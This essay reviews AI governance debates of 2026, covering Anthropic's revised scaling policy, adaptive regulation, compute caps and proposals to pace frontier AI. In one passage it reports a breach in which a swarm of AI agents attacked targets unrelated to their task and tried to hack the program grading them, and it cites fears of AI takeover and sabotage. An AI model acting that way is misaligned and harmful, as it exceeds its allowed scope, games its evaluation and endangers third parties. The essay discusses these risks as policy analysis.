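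Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still commits the company to delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Otherwise, the company must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, along with a list of nonbinding safety goals. An April update clarified that it may still pause whenever it sees fit.

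The main reason Anthropic gives is that risk depends on all developers. It argues that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also says the thresholds proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most quick biology tests, and more powerful models are available by the time longer studies finish. Governments have also moved slowly, and the research organisation RAND considers the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

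Karnofsky also gives honesty as a reason. Under the old policy, Anthropic could have been forced to pause alone if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models had not. He does not think the company made any unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

Anthropic would still delay in two situations, but neither is likely to arise often. Clear evidence of a lead is hard to obtain when rivals catch up within months, and strong evidence about every competitor's safety is even harder to obtain. In the earlier example of two countries, a promise to wait if the other waits could lead to the better outcome for both, but only if each could check what the other was doing. Anthropic has made this kind of promise but has no way to check what its competitors are doing.

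Williams and Freund point out that the old commitment was always conditional. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival, and the 2024 version extended this to any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. The bigger change is that Anthropic now starts with weaker protections, which it will strengthen if others do or if it is clearly ahead, instead of strict ones that it could relax if others were lax. Williams and Freund worry that this makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will retreat from their own commitments without publishing comparable reports. They still prefer the new policy to a promise they had doubted Anthropic would keep.

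### Moving the threshold

Critics of such policies expected companies to reinterpret the thresholds once they reached them, and Anthropic's record gives these critics some support. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the range of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop, excluding all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. It argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a trick that defeated the safeguards was more likely to lead to this than theft by one of a few employees.

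In its 2023 policy, Anthropic had also promised to define ASL-4 by the time a model reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that no public definition existed when Opus 4 came out, although Anthropic said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4. The company had withdrawn the promise two months before the release, arguing that dangerous capabilities do not emerge in neat levels.

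A change in February 2026 is more troubling. One threshold was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Crossing it would have obliged the company to write a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that it was getting harder to be confident and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3 dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so the public lost less than the change in wording suggests.

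In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected fundamental revisions and had placed his hopes in regulation, not a voluntary pause. But he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had made a binding commitment. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's terms, the old promise was not time-consistent, because the company would have had reason to drop it when it began to bind.

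When one company writes, interprets and amends a rule, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a revision corrects a real mistake or is merely convenient. A law would take at least some of those jobs away from the company. So far, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act require developers to produce safety frameworks. Karnofsky sees no law that comes close to requiring them to pause.

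### Definitions, reviews and expiry dates

Legislators face the same uncertainty as companies and find it harder to revise their rules. Adaptive regulation tries to solve this by including a way to tighten, loosen or end a rule as evidence arrives. In the simplest method, the legislature states the aim and lets an agency update the technical definitions.

California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. *Radical Optionality*, a 2026 essay by Winter and Bullock, argues that the Chinese company DeepSeek made this threshold more or less obsolete within months. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the threshold would have required a new bill, which would have taken much longer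 than a change by an agency.

"Obsolete" is a little strong. The threshold would still have covered developers that spent over $100 million, and the cost of a final run excludes earlier experiments. But the threshold would not have covered a cheap model with similar abilities, which is a serious fault in a law about dangerous abilities. Earlier drafts of the bill had a more flexible definition. Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the fixed figure to reassure start-ups that the law would never apply to them, an assurance that isn't possible if an agency can change the threshold.

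Agencies can update only what the legislature leaves to them. The EU's AI Act lets the European AI Office largely decide which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". But the Act itself specifies that models are regulated rather than companies, so it is often unclear whether a firm that modifies an existing model has made a new one that brings its own legal duties.

A review date obliges officials to look at a rule again, but the rule stays if they do nothing. An expiry date ends the rule unless the legislature renews it. This protects against bad rules that nobody gets round to repealing, but good rules may also be lost through neglect, and companies may put off expensive compliance in the hope that the rule will lapse. Expiry therefore suits a rule if letting it lapse by mistake would be easy to put right. A review date is safer for a rule against releasing something that nobody can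 recall, because the release could happen during a single lapse.

### Trials that widen in stages

Regulators can also let a product reach more people as they learn about it. Guerreiro and colleagues work out how large the first trial should be. A larger trial is more likely to reveal any harm but exposes more people to it. The best size therefore depends on how the expected loss to each tester compares with the expected gain to everyone who might use the product later.

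Suppose a million people might eventually use an algorithm. A trial with 10,000 users would be certain to produce useful information about its harms, and a trial with 2,500 would have a 50% chance of doing so. The regulator expects each tester to lose 100 units, and each of the million people to gain 1 unit on average if the trial produces useful information. The larger trial has an expected loss of 1,000,000 units and an equal expected gain, so it is not worth running. The smaller trial has an expected loss of 250,000 units and an expected gain of 500,000, and it is the best size in the model.

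A more optimistic developer, which expects each tester to lose only 50 units, would choose the trial with 10,000 users. Making the developer pay for harm would not change its choice, because it expects to owe little. Bankruptcy also limits how much it can be made to pay. The regulator could instead charge a tax in advance, but it cannot observe what developers believe, so they would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. A cap of 2,500 users, followed by a decision to approve or withdraw the product, avoids both problems.

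Financial regulators already do something similar. In 2015, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority set up a "sandbox" for testing new products on limited groups of customers, and more than 50 other regulators have followed. This approach works only if withdrawing an algorithm ends its effects, so it applies to a service that a company hosts but not to published weights.

Regulators could also loosen human oversight in stages. Suppose a state let an AI system prescribe acne creams without a doctor's visit. A physician might approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then check only a weekly sample.

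These numbers would be large enough to catch common mistakes but not rare ones. If none of the first 100 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. If none of the first 500 does, it could still be as high as 0.6%. A harm that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 39% chance of appearing among 500. That may be acceptable for acne creams, which a patient can stop using, but the same schedule would be reckless for a drug that could cause permanent injury. Whether a trial expands should also depend on what the reviewers find, not just on how many patients have taken part.

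### Building the capacity to regulate

Flexible rules need an agency that can operate them, and Winter and Bullock think governments should start building one immediately. *Radical Optionality* assumes that AI might transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly within ten years, and that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. It also assumes that governments will inevitably have to oversee a technology with such military importance, and that they need years to build the capacity to do it well.

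The last assumption turns an argument for waiting into one for early action, because a government can regulate later only if it has the people, information and legal powers by then. Winter and Bullock say it takes time to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and design lawful powers. Some of this can be done quickly. Britain announced its AI institute in November 2023 and was publishing test results for leading models by the following May. But Britain gave the institute about ten times the funding of its American counterpart, CAISI, and testing models is easier than writing and enforcing rules for them.

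Their programme starts by having developers report sensitive details to the federal government and publish the rest. Auditors would later check both the developers' plans and their compliance. A Biden-era proposal would have required about five companies to send the Commerce Department the equivalent of one email every few months. The programme would also protect employees from retaliation for warning the government of a serious danger, even if their company had broken no law. SB 53 currently protects only staff whose job is to manage catastrophic risks.

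Congress would also establish CAISI in law and fund more evaluations of frontier models. The government would write security standards for AI companies and could make compliance a condition of federal contracts. To compete for staff, it would raise salaries, speed up hiring and perhaps create a reserve of private experts to call on in an emergency.

Winter and Bullock also oppose an early federal ban on state AI laws. A proposal in Congress in June 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing most such laws for ten years. The final version cut the ban to five years, exempted some laws and applied only to states that accepted certain broadband funds. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Only 27 bills became law in 2023, so Winter and Bullock argue that a ban would be hard to reverse and that federal rules would be unlikely to replace it soon. If Congress waits, it can still override any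 state laws that prove burdensome.

Congress's slowness also weakens that last point, because Congress may fail to remove a bad state law just as it may fail to lift a bad ban. Winter and Bullock acknowledge this difficulty but reply that Congress usually overrides state laws in the same bill that sets a federal standard. That would not help a company facing fifty sets of rules while it waits for the bill, though Winter and Bullock consider this burden almost purely hypothetical so far.

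### More capacity, more temptation?

Regulators with new powers may look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that the powers to collect reports, hire experts and test models are not easily abused, and that elected officials can supervise the agencies. The suspension of Fable 5 in June supports part of their reply, because it showed that the government can take drastic action even without a procedure designed for it.

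They find it harder to answer the worry about democracy. An agency that can change rules quickly, perhaps without public consultation, is less accountable than a legislature. They propose limiting what legislators delegate and strengthening oversight. They also argue that an unprepared government is more likely to take emergency measures that nobody has debated. That argument is fair for emergencies, but it does not show how much routine rule-making a legislature should delegate.

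They leave broader emergency powers out of their programme because they worry about deliberate abuse. Their example is the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to them to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish a company for its position in a contract negotiation. They suggest requiring officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Even expert staff may not stay independent. A reader of AI Frontiers, commenting on Bullock's summary of the essay, argued that a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling makes it very difficult to build such a staff, because it lets the president remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will.

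### Is preparation cheap?

Winter and Bullock say their programme would cost companies almost nothing and that governments should spend almost without limit on it. They argue that even a 5% chance of some benefit would repay the money a thousand times over. But that reasoning would justify almost any programme with a small chance of helping, so it doesn't help a government decide which to fund first. It also holds only if the programme is unlikely to do harm, and they concede that badly designed reporting rules could become burdensome and that broad whistleblower protections could help employees take trade secrets. The supply of experts is also limited, and each one who joins a government agency is unavailable to a university or a company's safety team.

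The reporting and testing do look like a small burden compared with what they might reveal. The programme's larger drawback is that it gives the agency no authority to delay a release. Winter and Bullock themselves note that releasing a model as capable as Mythos Preview to the public without warning would probably have been legal. Even with excellent information, the agency could not stop such a release, and if the developer published the weights, a law passed the following year would come too late.

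An if-then statute could grant that authority in advance by specifying which finding lets an agency delay a release, how long the delay can last and which court hears appeals. Legislators would also have to decide who bears the burden of proof when tests are inconclusive, as they were for Claude Opus 4. An unclear result would stop the release if the developer must show that the risk is low, but allow it if the agency must show that the risk is high.

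## Does slowing AI keep choices open or give them away?

The burden of proof matters because regulators usually have to decide with little evidence. David Collingridge described their dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a government can still change how a technology develops but cannot foresee the harms well enough to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, people and industries depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission of the early 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

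Acting early does not solve the problem by itself, since that commission would have regulated dust. Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. Many people now hope that slowing AI down would bring a similar benefit by lengthening the period when society can still change course. Their opponents think a slowdown would give control of the technology to whoever did not slow down.

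### How much evidence to wait for

In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that AI rules should rest on scientific evidence and that governments should help produce it, for example by encouraging tests before release and protecting outside researchers.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had warned earlier that year, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, that the evidence may come too late. A high standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. It also suits industry. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues want governments to start with rules that generate evidence, such as requirements for outside risk assessments and incident reporting.

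Both papers call for more evidence and differ mainly over what governments should do before it arrives. The second *International AI Safety Report*, led by Yoshua Bengio and published in February 2026, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A sensible standard of proof would depend on how reversible the rule and the harm are. A reporting requirement needs little evidence because a government can easily drop it, while a long halt to development needs more.

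### From a pause to a slower pace

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, but no leading developer stopped.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that year's models could not deceive people or act coherently in the world, so research on them would have revealed little about dangerous systems. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In the earlier worked example, this would mean the test caught very few harmful technologies. But his argument covers only what researchers could have learned from the models. Governments could have used the six months to recruit experts and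 draft legal powers.

By July 2026, staff at the leading companies were asking for the means to slow AI down if it ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. This was a more modest request than a pause, because the statement that 1,386 of them signed, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), does not ask anyone to slow down yet. It warns that AI may soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun human control. It argues that society "may need the option to buy time" and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for doing so.

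The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, but most employees did not sign. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count from the first evening showing that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed. Mowshowitz separates whether to slow AI now from whether to prepare to, and thinks preparation should start at once so that slowing down is an option.

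Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that asking only for an option understates the danger. He believes that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone, and to someone with that view, the word "option" makes something necessary sound like a backup plan. Some signatories hold similar views. In a personal comment beside the statement, Leo Gao of OpenAI called the race "deadly" and said survival depended on coordinating to slow it. The mild wording probably attracted people who would not have signed a call to stop, but it also left governments free to build the tools and never use them.

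Amodei's essay, published on 12 September, argued for slowing down immediately, partly because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors (recursive self-improvement). His other reason was the breach at Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well. Under his proposal, which he called pacing, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe.

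### What companies and governments did next

Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all endorsed the general idea within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, everyone would know it was "another bid for regulatory capture". Altman said OpenAI would not wait for Congress, but added that pacing did not mean stopping (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*).

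The firmest early promise was Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, with offices, badges and company laptops. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Evaluators do not slow AI development themselves, but they could provide a way to check what Anthropic's competitors were doing, which its promise to match their caution had lacked.

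*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation at the end of November. By then, Anthropic was working with such evaluators and had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to secure its weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

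The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much time these measures would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the group's median figures, which are highly uncertain:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, for every model | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
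| 60–90-day wait, for every model | 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The six-week training delay amounts to an estimated two or three days only, because the company's research continued in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland views the wait more favourably, partly because it lets a company practise the method.

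The US government has also moved toward outside checks. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to Anthropic's for the whole industry, and officials have since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released. OpenAI backed another, the FRONTIER Act, in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Winter and Bullock's programme lacks the authority to delay a release, which any of the three proposals could supply.

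Talks with China have produced less. Around a state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. A hotline may help both governments respond to an accident, but it does not oblige either to develop AI more slowly. Amodei thinks the easiest agreement would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thinks a deal to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

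### A cap on computing power for research

Companies that say they are slowing down need a way to prove it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), the AI Futures Project's most concrete proposal, starts with audited disclosure of how each company uses its computing power. The company would log every job on its chips, with details such as who ran it, on what type of chip and for how long. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, then sort the jobs by whether they helped make AI more capable. It would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would verify them.

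The second step is to move computing power away from improving capabilities and toward customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean illustrate this with a hypothetical company:

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research to improve capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
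| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer conversations also count toward the capabilities total if the company trains on them, which brings the total in the second column to 20%. Larsen and Dean's main estimate, a rough calculation, is that a stricter cap of 15% starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", or runaway self-improvement, by a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent AI from taking over, and that governments should therefore use that time to arrange something more durable.

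The estimate assumes that the cap starts on time and that companies obey it. It also depends on how much AI progress relies on computing power rather than on better ideas or more capable AI researchers, which nobody knows precisely. Capping the share of computing power used for capabilities also doesn't cap the amount. If the company in the table doubled its total computing power every year, then in just over two years 15% of the total would exceed the amount it now uses for capabilities. A government that wanted a lasting slowdown would have to keep lowering the percentage.

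Another difficulty is that a company could cheat by describing capabilities research as safety work, and some research is both. Larsen and Dean would count anything that improves capabilities at all as capabilities research, but admit that they cannot draw a crisp line. An earlier plan, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), would avoid the classification by making companies publish nearly all the code and results from their safety computing, which would remove much of the advantage of hiding other work there. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks limits on inputs are fairly easy to game and would combine them with safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.

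Amodei prefers to block models that reach certain abilities without matching improvements in safety, much as an if-then commitment would. The AI Futures Project doubts that this is the right method yet, because judging a model's risk is subjective. Its August plan did include a ceiling on risk as a later, harder step, with an example limit of 1% existential risk per month, which would permit about 11% over a year. Counting chip-hours is cruder, but auditors are more likely to agree on the result.

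### What a cautious company loses

A company that slows down alone may lose customers, staff and influence over how the industry develops. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported broad agreement that slowing down alone was not viable for any lab. Amodei argues that a leading company can lead others to adopt safer practices. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice.

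He also admits that leading the race speeds it up, and that a company can exert some of this pull without being first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees the second point as a reason not to race for the lead, especially if the safety standards Anthropic is spreading are too low. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to any self-regulation by the industry, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it.

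Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he and Lifland are both right, Anthropic gave up a good part of its lead to delay dangerous AI by a few days. It may still have gained better security and a safer model. But a company that delays alone loses a lot of ground to give everyone else a little more time, which is a reason for a rule that applies to all companies.

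### Losing ground to China

The same argument applies between countries, where the stakes are higher. Amodei says democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead. If that lead is about five months, in line with the earlier estimates for open models, a one-year delay from the 15% cap would leave the United States seven months behind, unless China slowed down too.

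China might slow down somewhat even without an agreement. Lifland and colleagues argue that if American companies progressed more slowly, their Chinese rivals would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. The effect would be largest if Chinese developers depend heavily on copying. In the example, Chinese progress would have to be delayed by more than seven months for the United States to stay ahead, and the effect would shrink as the gap closed because there would be less left to copy.

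Export controls on chips could also slow China. Mowshowitz thinks these controls and its existing lead allow the United States to take reasonable precautions, and Leicht doubts that competition with China will still be enough to stop American politicians from acting. Neither claim shows that the lead could cover the delay of many years that Lifland believes safety requires. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing the race.

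A pause of this kind is a real option because it comes with a way out. Its downside depends on how quickly the United States could tell that negotiations had failed. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 427* complains that debates about pausing rarely reach this question because critics keep wrongly assuming that a pause has to be unilateral.

### Leaving open models to China

Some people fear that if American companies withhold their open models, developers around the world will build on Chinese ones. The United States could then lose influence over the technical standards, safeguards and political assumptions built into everyday software. Developers who have adapted a product to one family of models may be reluctant to switch.

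This is a good reason to publish some American models, but a weaker reason to publish the most dangerous ones. An American release would not recall a Chinese model, and it would give attackers another model to choose from. A company can also compete for most users with models that lack dangerous abilities. Lost market share is usually easier to recover than published weights.

Slowing the frontier is compatible with supporting open models unless it requires limits on what people do with published models. The statement *Pacing the Frontier* is about how quickly companies develop the most advanced systems, while the open letter defending open weights is about who may have the weights afterwards. Willison noted that the two appeared within days of each other. OpenAI later signed the letter, and its chief scientist signed the statement.

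### Whether a pause can be undone

Leicht disputes the view that companies could reverse a pause in AI development simply by starting again. In *Press Play to Continue*, he argued that AI was developing under unusually good conditions: several companies were competing, democracies controlled the supply of advanced chips, and there was no large stock of unused computing power that could produce a sudden jump. A pause could scare off the investors who fund this development. Other groups would still want advanced AI, and might pursue it later in secret, under government control or outside the United States. He says it would be a "blunder" to halt progress and resume from a worse position.

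Leicht also expects politics to produce a worse pause than the one safety advocates propose. A broad public movement against AI might win a national halt to construction or training without the international agreement and export controls those advocates want. A pause is meant to improve conditions by giving researchers and governments time to work, but whether it does depends on how they use that time, and a law that only stopped data centres would not make them use it well.

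The opposite worry is that a pause would never end. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that heavy investment drives AI's rapid progress and would be hard to revive once it lost momentum. Progress would then depend on chips gradually improving. wolajacy thinks never building superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction, because without it everyone alive today would die of ordinary causes. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a long delay would cause many more such deaths.

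These objections are strongest against a complete halt. A cap on research computing lets companies keep selling what they have, and the company in Larsen and Dean's example would serve customers with more than twice as much computing power as before, which would help keep revenue coming in. Leicht is more favourable to pacing than to a pause, and thinks a slower pace might even protect the industry from a harsher crackdown later. Investors who had paid for rapid progress could still withdraw, so a slowdown is not perfectly reversible either.

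### When the forecasts shorten

Forecasts of runaway AI progress in 2027 became more credible during the autumn of 2026, according to Leicht. Such forecasts weaken the case for letting development continue while governments wait for evidence, because passing a law can take longer than developing a new generation of models. Quarterly reports are also of little use if a danger arises and spreads between one report and the next.

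How much a slowdown helps depends on how soon a dangerous model is expected. Suppose the tools for controlling AI's pace take 12 months to build, and a dangerous model is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 24 months. The tools have a 50% chance of being ready first. A slowdown that delayed the model by six months would raise this to 75%. If the model is instead due within 15 months, the same slowdown helps more, raising the chance from 20% to 60%. But if the model is due within six months, the slowdown doesn't help, because the tools would still be late.

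If the shortest forecasts are right, an option that takes a year to prepare is therefore of very little use, so Soares's complaint has some force. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could order a simple pause with almost no preparation, for example by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. Such an order would be blunt and carry the risks Leicht describes, but it would be available before the better tools were ready.
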